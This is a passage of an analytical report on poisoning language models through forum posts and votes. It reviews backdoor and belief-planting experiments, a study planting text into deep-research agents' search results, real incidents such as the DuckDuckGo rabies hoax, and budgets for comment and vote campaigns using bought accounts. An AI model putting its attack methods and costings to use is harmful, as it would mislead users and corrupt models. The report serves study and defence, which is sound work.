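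Much of the benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on positive text chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative text also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, which would work against an attacker.

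These effects survived post-training in a larger model than any that Graf and colleagues used, so it doesn't erase everything a model learns from untriggered text. But producing the effects took about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to 34 million comments as long as Brennock's, or nearly three times the number of posts and comments made on Reddit in a day. Tice and colleagues also found that most of the benefit remained when they added the positive text only during midtraining, the last 10% of tokens before post-training. If the same is true of planted opinions, a forum post that reaches midtraining could matter much more than one that reaches only pretraining.

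### Larger models

The largest models in these pretraining experiments are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The belief manipulation experiments used at most 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens in the 2024 experiment, and 1.3 billion parameters and 52 billion tokens in Graf and colleagues' work. If 250 documents were still enough in a training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, they would make up only 0.000007% of it, and nobody has published a test of a rate that low.

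Existing trends don't show how planted text would affect a commercial model. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor became more effective as models grew, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference during tuning. This may be because clean post-training data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can change how a model expresses an opinion, but almost never contains the backdoor's trigger. Commercial post-training is also much more extensive than the tuning in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues add that nobody knows how midtraining would affect their backdoors.

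Repeating the experiments at full size would be extremely expensive for an outside researcher. In 2024, Zhang and his co-authors proposed a cheaper approach, in which developers would plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates in the large models they were already training, then check which backdoors survived.

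## Have real campaigns changed chatbot answers, and by which route?

At least one hoax that began on Reddit has changed what an AI search tool told its users, and companies now plant posts there hoping to do the same. In the cases with enough detail to judge, the text reached the answer through retrieval. No documented forum campaign has changed what a model learned in training. The closest case was an accident involving a few people who counted as a hobby.

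### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

r/biohackers is a subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and living longer. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a group of compounds that companies often sell without medical approval. According to Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said that sellers had been planting posts for AI search engines to find. Marketers call this answer engine optimisation, after the older business of getting a page to the top of Google.

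In *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the news site 404 Media reports an example from one of the moderators, in which a user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had filled with comments, the user added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking. The moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

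This is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that any chatbot recommended the app. It therefore can't show a route either, although the moderators complained about AI search, which uses retrieval.

People were selling planted posts before AI search existed. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a service that automatically replied to Reddit threads with mentions of a customer's product, when the main goal was to rank high in Google's results. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's founder showed off as examples. The same posts can now influence chatbot answers as well as Google rankings. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit is trying to stop them, and a Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

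Better evidence of changed answers comes from content published outside forums. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how a company put a fake study online and AI search tools repeated its claims about a medical product. Germain also tried the method himself by publishing a web page that praised his talent for eating hot dogs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools soon repeated the claim.

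The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed this stunt in a post called *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the claim did not reach the chatbots through training data. They repeated it within a day, and no developer collects, filters and trains on a web page that quickly.

Forum posts can affect AI answers even when nobody planted them for that purpose. In 2024, Google's AI search told people to put glue in pizza sauce, a suggestion from a 2013 Reddit joke. There was no organised campaign, and the joke's author presumably wasn't thinking about language models. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* ties the mistake to Google's licensing deal with Reddit, but the deal doesn't show that a model trained on the joke. Google's tool had found the old thread in a search.

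### Thirteen added words

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, measured how far one planted comment could spread through retrieval. Deep-research agents split a user's question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations.

The agents kept returning to the same few pages, which can limit how much their many searches dilute any single comment. The researchers asked three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions in 11 groups of related questions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved were on sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups had a user-written page that came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question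 about two vacuum cleaners.

An attacker can therefore influence answers on a whole subject by commenting on a page that repeatedly comes up for questions about it, without having to guess how people will phrase those questions.

To test this without misleading real people, the researchers used software to intercept and alter the agent's search results instead of changing live web pages. The software added about 13 words to the entry for one frequently retrieved page. Each addition promoted something fictional, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca. The entry was normally a snippet of about 25 words, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what the agent received from that page.

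| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Reports naming the product, when retrieved | Reports naming the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The study's headline range of 38–51% is the middle column, so it applies only when the search returned the altered page. Across all runs the range was 22–37%. (The paper's abstract calls the higher range a citation rate for all reports, but its results section and tables agree with the figures here.)

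Planting text on three pages instead of one raised the overall rate to 33–46%. Results varied widely by subject. When the search returned the planted text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements rarely returned the same user-written page twice, so the attacker had almost no predictable page to target.

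Agents can also read whole pages. In a second experiment, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, again using three pages per subject. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, but when it was present, 30–53% of reports named the product.

After hearing about the spam on supplement forums, the researchers ran another test with 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts about supplements and similar compounds. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10%. This result is the closest available estimate of what the r/biohackers spammers could achieve.

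### Why this is retrieval, and how far it applies

The agents in these experiments used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports, and nobody retrained it. Information about Sol Azteca could reach the model only through the search results. When the search didn't return the altered page, none of the reports contained the invented names. Text learned in training would have been available to the model whatever the search returned.

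Retrieval also avoids most of the obstacles that keep a comment out of a training set. The sentence about Sol Azteca is about 80 characters long, so Dolma's filter, which requires at least 500, would have removed it. Even if it had passed, it would have been one text among billions, whereas in an agent's search results it was one of a few dozen pages at most.

The experiment assumes that the comment stays online and that its text appears in the search snippet, but a real campaign couldn't count on either. The researchers didn't measure how many such comments moderators would delete. The software always put the 13 words into the snippet, whereas a search engine chooses which part of a thread to show and may not choose a new comment at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell say that text near the top of a thread is more likely to appear in a snippet, and that fake upvotes could move a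 comment there. So votes might matter for retrieval too, although the study didn't test them.

For whole threads, the researchers put the planted text at the end. This made the attack harder, because an agent that shortens long pages might never reach that text.

The effect on commercial products is less clear. The researchers couldn't intercept these products' searches, so they could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, and every group of questions had at least one such page that recurred. OpenAI Deep Research cited three such pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations. OpenAI's agent may avoid forums, or it may read them without citing them. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, old model by 2026, and a stronger one might be less likely to recommend a restaurant that only one commenter mentioned.

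### The defences they tested

The simplest defence is to ignore user-written sites. The researchers blocked Co-STORM from reading eight of them, which stops any attack that depends on those sites. Co-STORM then read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and didn't search for replacements. The average score a language model gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and wouldn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, since someone trying to cancel an internet contract probably learns more from other customers than from the company's website. A better test would ask people whether the reports helped them. Blocking also doesn't stop planted text on sites that aren't on the list.

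Another option is to screen what the agent reads by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. This could catch some earlier attacks on retrieval, which used computer-optimised strings of near-gibberish. But when the researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, the planted text was slightly easier to predict than what Reddit users write. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore have removed more user posts than advertisements. Reversing the filter would help only a little. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of three such measures could identify the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

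A language model could instead check each snippet for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated how many extra model calls this would take, but not how well it would work. Checking only user-written pages would add 7–11% to an agent's language model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. Manipulation is hard to detect because an honest customer who recommends a restaurant writes much the same sentence as a dishonest one.

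The last defence checked the agent's finished reports for odd ones. Reports with a planted recommendation were very similar to clean reports on the same question, and more similar than clean reports on related questions were to one another. This comparison favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Still, a measure of overall similarity will not pick out a report in which one sentence has changed.

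### The false report of President Trump's death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which shows short generated answers above the search results, displayed the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story began as a running joke on Reddit that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and a later version added that he had bitten Trump first.

Sources give different names for the subreddit responsible. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* and Dellinger's (2026) *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* both name r/poisonai. Tom's Guide reported that it had 45,000 subscribers and had started that January. Two months later, Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, called it "r/poison" and reported that it had 46,000 followers and had also started in January. Because the sizes and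 start dates match so closely, "r/poison" is almost certainly r/poisonai with its name cut short. r/PoisonFountain is a different, much smaller subreddit.

Members of r/poisonai post absurd claims and pretend to believe them, with the stated purpose of getting those claims into AI systems. For example, one member posted that American regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup.

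The rabies story reached DuckDuckGo from Reddit through a fake news site. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) explains that the site, which seemed to run largely on AI, had turned the subreddit's posts into an article. This gave the joke a second source that looked independent of the first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited the article along with an unrelated report from ABC News.

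Several accounts treat the episode as a case of poisoned training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public list of AI incidents, puts the error down to poisoned training data. Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story. The evidence points firmly to retrieval:

- Search Assist works by retrieval. DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that it scans the web for relevant content, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources.
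- The answer linked to the fake article.
- The article gave June 7 as the date of death, and reporters were writing about DuckDuckGo's answer by June 25. That left 18 days, about a third of the time that the largest of the first Olmo 3 models needed for training and evaluation.
- DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models. Dellinger lists five, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, five months before r/poisonai existed.
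- DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer soon afterwards. It could do so without retraining anything.

The fake article also had little competition. In a widely shared screenshot, the user had searched for "when did trump die of rabies", which few honest pages discuss. A search for the president's schedule that week would have found thousands of pages showing he was alive. The case shows that a forum joke can reach an AI answer, but not that it can do so when accurate reporting is plentiful.

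Nobody has measured whether upvotes helped. Members of r/poisonai presumably upvoted the story, and a popular post is easier for an automated news site to find. But the fake site could have picked it up without the votes.

### How common is deliberate poisoning?

The developer of Poison Fountain, the data-poisoning service described earlier, uses the subreddit r/PoisonFountain to announce and discuss it. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, counted 306 posts there up to June 2026. The service targets training data through websites, not forum posts. Some of its output has reached Common Crawl, but there is no evidence that it has changed a model.

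To measure how often people discuss such efforts, the same researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits about AI. They found 3,312 that described an action against AI, such as blocking crawlers or altering artwork so that image models can't learn from it. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, or about one in every 6,200 of all the posts collected.

Even this figure includes a lot of talk, because a post counted as an action if it asked how to use a tool or discussed one at any length. When the researchers read whole threads about nine of the best-known tools, 57 of 465 contained a claim that somebody had deployed one. Of the threads in anti-AI communities that announced a tool's release, 46% also contained doubts about whether it worked.

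The count also misses the kind of campaign that fooled DuckDuckGo. r/poisonai is not among the 25 subreddits, and the researchers found their candidates by searching for the names of tools and known tactics, so they could miss people who simply post lies without a tool. The 4.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much these communities discuss poisoning, but it is a poor guide to how much false text people are posting online.

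Voting comes up only in passing. A few posts in a pro-AI subreddit proposed coordinated voting, among other actions, against the other side of an argument on Reddit, not to influence a training set.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-documented case of forum users affecting a model without retrieval dates from early 2023. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two independent researchers, were studying the tokens used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 when they found some strange ones, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Other strange tokens produced evasions, insults or unrelated words.

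The explanation is how a model's vocabulary is built. Before training GPT-2, OpenAI ran a separate program over a large sample of text to choose the model's tokens. The program started with the 256 possible bytes, which are enough to spell anything. It then found the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurred most often, merged them into a new token, and repeated this 50,000 times. Common words became single tokens, and so did any other string that appeared often enough.

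SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a regular on r/counting, a Reddit forum where users take turns posting the next whole number. Several of the other strange tokens were the usernames of other heavy posters there. These users posted so often that their names were among the most frequent strings in the sample.

OpenAI seems to have left most of this material out when it trained the models themselves. So the vocabulary contained tokens that almost never appeared in the training data, and training hardly adjusted the numbers that represented them. The models had therefore learned almost nothing about how to respond to these tokens. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its data to confirm this account, but it fits the behaviour well, and other researchers have since found undertrained tokens in many other models.

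Retrieval can't be the cause, because these versions of GPT-3 had no access to the web. A handful of forum users unintentionally changed widely used language models, and nobody noticed for years.

The counters affected the list of tokens but taught the models nothing about numbers, Reddit or themselves, so this wasn't a successful rehearsal for poisoning. The strange behaviour arose because their posts were missing from the later training data. If Brennock flooded a forum with its own name in the same way, it could end up with a chatbot that couldn't say "Brennock". The fault was also easy to remove, as the tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4 splits the username into ordinary pieces.

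### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots, the Pravda network, uses websites rather than a forum. Its roughly 150 sites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, the project suggested that they might be meant for crawlers. It called this practice "LLM grooming".

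NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot every claim in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no useful answer. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

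Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a very different result that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, after questioning four chatbots about claims linked to the network. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. These references came up mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. On this view, the chatbots used these sites because their searches on obscure subjects found little else, as happened when Search Assist repeated the rabies story.

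The two audits disagree partly because of the questions they used. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and a chatbot that complies with them may be following instructions without having been influenced by its training data or search results. The audits' figures for links are closer, at 12% of answers (56) in NewsGuard's audit and 8% in the later study.

Links to the network are evidence of retrieval. But about 150 of NewsGuard's answers repeated a falsehood, and at least 90 or so of those had no link to the network, which makes their source harder to identify. The false claims in those answers might have come from training data, uncited search results, other Russian media, or the premise of a leading question. Neither audit was designed to distinguish these sources, so the existing measurements can't show whether the network has changed any model's weights.

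### A test that would tell the routes apart

A direct test would be to ask the same questions of two versions of a model, one trained on data from before a campaign and one on data from after it. The tester would ask each question many times with search off, then again with search on. The developer's programming interface, or a downloadable model run offline, would be safer than an ordinary chat window, which may search without making it obvious.

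| When the planted claim appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In both versions, but only with search on | Retrieval |
| With search off, but only in the later version | Training |
| In both versions, even with search off | An older source, a guess or a leading question |

The tester also needs control claims, equally odd statements that nobody has posted anywhere. A newer model may be more willing to go along with any strange question, and the controls would reveal that. If R is the share of answers that repeat a claim, the effect of training on the planted text is

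(R_after − R_before) for planted claims − (R_after − R_before) for control claims.

If the rate rises from 1% to 6% for planted claims and from 1% to 2% for controls, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 1% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 770 independent answers from each version, before adding any controls. The tester would also need to ask more than one question, since a result from a single question might not apply to others.

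r/poisonai offers the material for such a test without anyone having to plant more falsehoods. Its members have been inventing claims since January 2026, and posts carry dates and scores. But the most famous claim is now the worst one to use. A model trained after June 2026 could have learned the rabies story from any of the news reports that mocked it, and might well describe it correctly as a hoax. Obscure claims that never left the subreddit would be more informative. A tester could also check whether models repeat the high-scoring ones more often, though other people are more likely to have copied those elsewhere, so a difference wouldn't prove that a developer had used the votes.

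Stated cutoff dates add some uncertainty, because developers may use newer text in post-training than in pretraining. Comparing several model versions released over a year or more would help. Nobody appears to have published a test like this for a forum campaign.

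## What would a campaign cost?

Getting 250 poisoned comments into a training set would probably cost several thousand dollars, while planting enough text to make up 0.001% of a large training set would probably cost tens of millions. Published prices and survival rates can only give an order of magnitude, because nobody has measured how many planted comments stay online long enough for a crawler to copy them.

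| What the money buys | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 included web comments | $130 | $6,300 | $630,000 |
| 0.001% of a 5.93-trillion-token training set | $600,000 | $30 million | $3 billion |
| 11 reversed preference labels | $2 | $9 | $1,700 |
| 3,850 reversed preference labels | $600 | $3,000 | $590,000 |
| One comment for chatbots to find in a search | 2 cents | $9 | $3,200 |

The low column combines the lowest prices with the most favourable assumptions, and the high column does the reverse, so neither is likely. The figures exclude wages for the people who plan and run the campaign, which could easily be the largest expense for the cheaper aims.

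### The cost of one included comment

An attacker pays for every comment, including those that moderators delete and filters discard. The cost of each comment that reaches the training set is therefore

(t + a + v) / (s × p).

Here t is the price of the text, a is the comment's share of the price of an account, and v is the price of any votes. The variable s is the chance that the comment gets past moderation and stays online until someone copies the page, and p is the chance that it then reaches the training set. If a comment costs 10 cents to post, one in ten stays online until someone copies the page, and 4% of those reach the training set, each included comment costs 0.10 / (0.1 × 0.04), or $25.

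### Prices of accounts, comments and votes

Many sites check that new users are real people by asking them to enter a code from a text message. A large market sells these codes in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 sites in 197 countries. Over the year to July 2025, the average was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The index's *Methodology* page puts the typical price at about 50 cents.

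A verification code doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one provider and more than 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than 29 cents from the second.

Other sellers offer ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found prices from 0.8 euro cents on Instagram to 71.5 euro cents on the Russian network VKontakte. An account costs more if it needs its own phone plan, as on X's fact-checking system, which accepts only numbers from trusted carriers. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts that price at $3 a month. None of these prices are for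 Reddit.

Each of the three price levels below is the cost of an account divided by an assumed number of comments. As a rough check, the last row gives prices researchers found for comments or similar tasks.

| | Cheap | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an account | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3 |
| Comments per account (assumed) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Account cost per comment | $0.01 | $0.10 | $1 |
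| Price of a comment or similar task | €0.007 | $0.12 | $1 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and his co-authors received 17,442 fake comments on advertisements for €121, or about 0.7 euro cents each. The average is so low partly because sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram. Their report gives €252 as the total for two different sets of purchases, so an average over everything they bought would be unreliable. Clients of an online marketplace for small tasks paid 12 cents for a commenting task in 2016–17, according to Héder (2018), in *A black market for upvotes and likes*. Some of those tasks required three comments, so a single comment often cost less. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports a median payment of $1 per worker for social media manipulation on a marketplace where AI agents hire people. It found only five such listings, though one had room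 for 500 workers.

Generating the text adds almost nothing to these prices. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a 50-token comment from a language model would cost a twentieth of a cent.

The best estimate of the price of Reddit votes is nearly a decade old. Héder counted 77,104 upvotes that clients bought over a year for $5,434, or about 8 cents each with the marketplace's 10% fee added. More recently, Selvam and colleagues estimated that ten ratings on X would cost $30.50, because each rating needs its own $3 account and 5 cents' worth of labour. If each account gave 100 ratings a month, a rating would cost 8 cents, the same as Héder's figure. The price of a vote therefore depends mainly on how often a campaign reuses its accounts, and reuse makes the accounts easier to detect.

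Brennock, the fictional lock maker, could use these prices to budget for a Reddit comment. The text costs a fraction of a cent, the comment's share of the account costs 10 cents, and the two upvotes needed to reach a minimum score of 3 cost 16 cents, for a total of about 26 cents. The earlier licensed feed example used invented rates in which half the comments stay up and a fifth of those pass a developer's filters. At those rates, each comment that gets into the training data costs $2.60, more than half of which pays for votes.

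Hiring professionals costs more. The Hustle's *#Fakecomments* describes an agency that charged about $1,300 a month for comments and votes on Reddit, which would pay for 5,000 of Brennock's comments at 26 cents each. The agency said it relied on people with old accounts and good reputations in their communities, so it probably posted far fewer. If 50 of its comments stayed up each month, each would have cost $26.

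### A backdoor through web comments

Getting 250 documents into a training set takes about 190,000 attempts on random web pages if the inclusion probability is 0.13%. Graf and colleagues suggest a range of 100,000 to one million, to allow for an inclusion probability lower than their estimate. But most of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section, in which case the attacker doesn't have to pay for a comment.

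On pages that have comments, about 4% of planted texts reach the training set (0.719 × 0.055), so the attacker needs about 6,300 comments. A program might look through 190,000 pages to find that many places to comment, or about one page in 30.

The 6,300 assumes that every comment appears on the page and that a crawler visits afterwards. In practice, there would be further losses:

- Only 23% of the pages in Graf and colleagues' larger count accept comments without an account. An attacker who skipped the rest would save the cost of accounts but would have to look through more than 800,000 pages.
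- Spam filters and site owners would reject some comments, and nobody has measured how many.
- A crawler may not return to a page after the comment appears. If it revisited only half of the pages in time, the attacker would need twice as many comments.

The table shows the cost of getting 250 documents included if the last two losses leave 50%, 10% or 1% of comments online for the crawler to copy. These percentages are assumptions.

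| Price per comment | 50% last (12,600 comments) | 10% last (63,000 comments) | 1% last (630,000 comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $130 | $630 | $6,300 |
| 10 cents | $1,300 | $6,300 | $63,000 |
| $1 | $13,000 | $63,000 | $630,000 |

The price per comment changes the total by a factor of 100, more than any other assumption here. However, price and survival are probably related, because the cheapest accounts are often the easiest for sites to recognise. If comments cost 1 cent each and 1% survive, the total is $6,300, the same as if they cost 10 cents and 10% survive. If they cost $1 and half survive, the total is $13,000. A cost of several thousand dollars is therefore more likely than either extreme.

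The middle estimate of 63,000 comments is large but not unprecedented. Héder found a single order for more than 63,000 YouTube comments in 2016–17.

Comment length could also raise the cost. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment contained about 420,000 tokens in total. Matching that with 50-token comments would take 8,400 comments, raising the middle estimate from $6,300 to about $210,000. Longer comments would reduce the number needed, but a comment containing several hundred random tokens would look much more like spam than the fluent text Graf and colleagues tested.

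### A preference at 0.001% of the training data

In a training set of 5.93 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share is about 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. To get that many comments into the training set, an attacker posting on random pages would need about 900 million attempts. If the attacker posted only on pages with comments and every comment stayed up, they would need 30 million.

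The campaign needs 30 million comments to stay up, enough for one on about two-fifths of the pages with comments in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. If only one comment in ten stays up, it must post 300 million, about four times the number of those pages. At 10 cents each, they would cost $30 million. The cost ranges from $600,000 to $3 billion across the same combinations of price and survival rate as before.

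The market might not be able to supply a campaign of this size. At five comments per account, 300 million comments require 60 million accounts, but the University of Cambridge reports that sellers have millions of verifications available for countries such as Britain and the United States. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced about $265,000 in payments to one provider of fake engagement over two years, less than 1% of $30 million. A buyer this large would probably push prices up, as ordinary surges in demand already seem to do. In the month before a national election, the price of a fake Telegram account rose by an average of 12%, and that of a WhatsApp account by 15%.

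The estimate depends most on whether the effect is determined by the planted text's share of the training data or by its total amount. For Graf and colleagues' largest model, a 0.001% share was only 520,000 tokens. If that amount were enough at any scale, the attacker would need to get 10,400 comments into the training data instead of 1.2 million, and the middle estimate would fall to about $260,000. Whichever sum the attacker spent, instruction tuning could still remove the preference before the chatbot was released.

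Writing longer comments would lower the cost a little. If comments as long as Brennock's cost the same to post as the short ones and survived equally often, about 370,000 included comments would be enough, and the middle estimate would be a little over $9 million.

### Reversing preference labels

An attacker can reverse a label in preference data by voting on answers that other people have already written. The cost is then the number of votes multiplied by the price per vote. An answer that is nine points behind another needs ten upvotes to overtake it.

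The timing rule in Stanford's SHP prevents this kind of reversal, so the estimate uses a hypothetical dataset with the same 385,000 pairs and no such rule. It assumes 2, 10 or 50 votes per label, since the margin varies from thread to thread.

| | 2 votes per label, 8 cents each | 10 votes per label, 8 cents each | 50 votes per label, $3.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 labels, a majority of 20 on one subject | $2 | $9 | $1,700 |
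| 3,850 labels, 1% of the dataset | $600 | $3,000 | $590,000 |

The $3.05 is the price of a vote from an account that votes once and is then abandoned. Reusing accounts changes the total by a factor of nearly 40, and the number of votes per label changes it by a factor of 25. A campaign could also cost less per label than the table suggests, because one answer can appear in many pairs. If ten votes moved a Brennock recommendation above five other answers, they would reverse five labels for the price of one.

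These prices apply only if every vote still counts when the builder copies the scores and the builder uses every targeted thread. If sites revoke half the votes before then, the attacker has to buy twice as many. If only one targeted thread in ten enters the dataset, the cost per reversed label is ten times as high.

New votes can't change a finished dataset, so these prices matter less than whether any developer will collect another one like it. Nine dollars is a low price for 11 labels, but an attacker would waste the money if nobody trained on them.

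### The same money spent on retrieval

A comment that a chatbot finds in a live search doesn't have to pass through a curation pipeline, so p disappears from the cost formula. One comment at 10 cents with ten upvotes at 8 cents each costs 90 cents. If one in ten such comments stays up, each lasting comment costs $9.

In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell, altering one page was enough to influence reports on a whole subject. A real attacker might have to pay for several comments, because search engines don't always show new ones. Even 100 lasting comments at $9 each would cost $900, a small fraction of the estimate for a training campaign that targets beliefs.

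Companies already pay for this kind of influence. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for AI assistants to find. Starting from two articles they had ordered for a fictitious company, they searched for other accounts with similar posting patterns and attributed 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms to 1,985 accounts.

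The researchers then asked AI assistants the shopping questions the articles were written to answer. Eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. These figures don't show how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 provided better evidence of cause by showing a similar service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days.

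One client makes road bikes. The network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand since June 2024, and Baidu's Wenxin assistant called it the "king" of road bikes in two of three runs. At 10 cents to $1 each, that many comments would cost $120 to $1,200, though full articles probably cost more. The network's entire known output since 2019 is less than 2% of the 30 million comments that the 0.001% campaign would need at minimum.

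Planting posts for models to retrieve can become a continuing expense, because posts may disappear from search results and competitors can publish their own. Many of the network's campaigns lasted for months. Planted text that a model has learned in training needs no further payments, but its effect lasts only until the developer replaces the model. A company that wants to sell locks this year would get much better value from targeting retrieval.

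### What money doesn't buy

Developers seldom announce when they will collect data for their next model. A campaign that plants its comments a week after the last crawl has no effect on that model, even if it buys ten times as many.

An attacker can spread the posts over a longer period, but keeping the accounts active costs money. At Selvam and colleagues' estimate of $3 per account per month, 1,000 accounts would cost $36,000 for a year, nearly six times the middle estimate for a backdoor. Votes are harder to time than text, because they must be included in the score on the day someone records it.

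The attacker also has to wait for the model's release to find out whether the campaign worked. They can then test a backdoor by typing the trigger, but a changed preference is much harder to confirm. If the test finds nothing, the attacker doesn't know whether moderators deleted the comments, the crawler missed them, the filters removed them or later training reversed their effect, so the next campaign could waste money in the same way.

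With retrieval, a buyer can ask a chatbot the relevant question the next day and stop paying if the product doesn't appear. This probably helps explain why retrieval manipulation is sold openly. Tang and colleagues found that since 2025 the network has published 2,628 articles advertising services that promise visibility in AI answers. A seller of training influence would have to ask customers to wait for a model's release, and couldn't prove before then that a single comment had reached the training set.

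## Can forums detect coordinated posting and voting?

A campaign's cost depends on how many of its comments and votes remain on the forum, which depends on whether the forum can detect that the campaign's accounts are working together. Large groups that repeat themselves are fairly easy to find. Small groups are much harder to find, and a forum that tries to catch them all will also flag ordinary users.

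### What a forum can see that outsiders can't

Anyone can see a Reddit comment's score, its author's username and roughly when it was posted. Reddit's staff can also see which accounts voted on it, when they voted, and which network addresses and devices they used. Suppose twelve accounts praise Brennock locks. An outsider sees only twelve similar opinions. If the accounts were all created on the same afternoon, log in from one phone and upvote one another within minutes, Reddit has much stronger evidence that they are coordinated.

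Private data can still be misleading, because people share network addresses at work, at university and through VPNs, which send many customers' traffic through the same addresses. Global Voices (2018) interviewed a user whom Reddit seems to have flagged by mistake while investigating Russian accounts. The user sometimes used a VPN, had closed one account and immediately opened another, and had logged into two accounts from a phone. An ordinary user might do all of these things, as might someone running fake accounts.

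Volunteer moderators have less information than Reddit's staff. Reddit gives them tools for identifying likely spam accounts, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search results*, but they also rely on reading an account's old posts. Users can now hide those posts, and the marketing news site PPC Land reports that moderators have complained about bot operators exploiting this.

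### How much similarity is too much?

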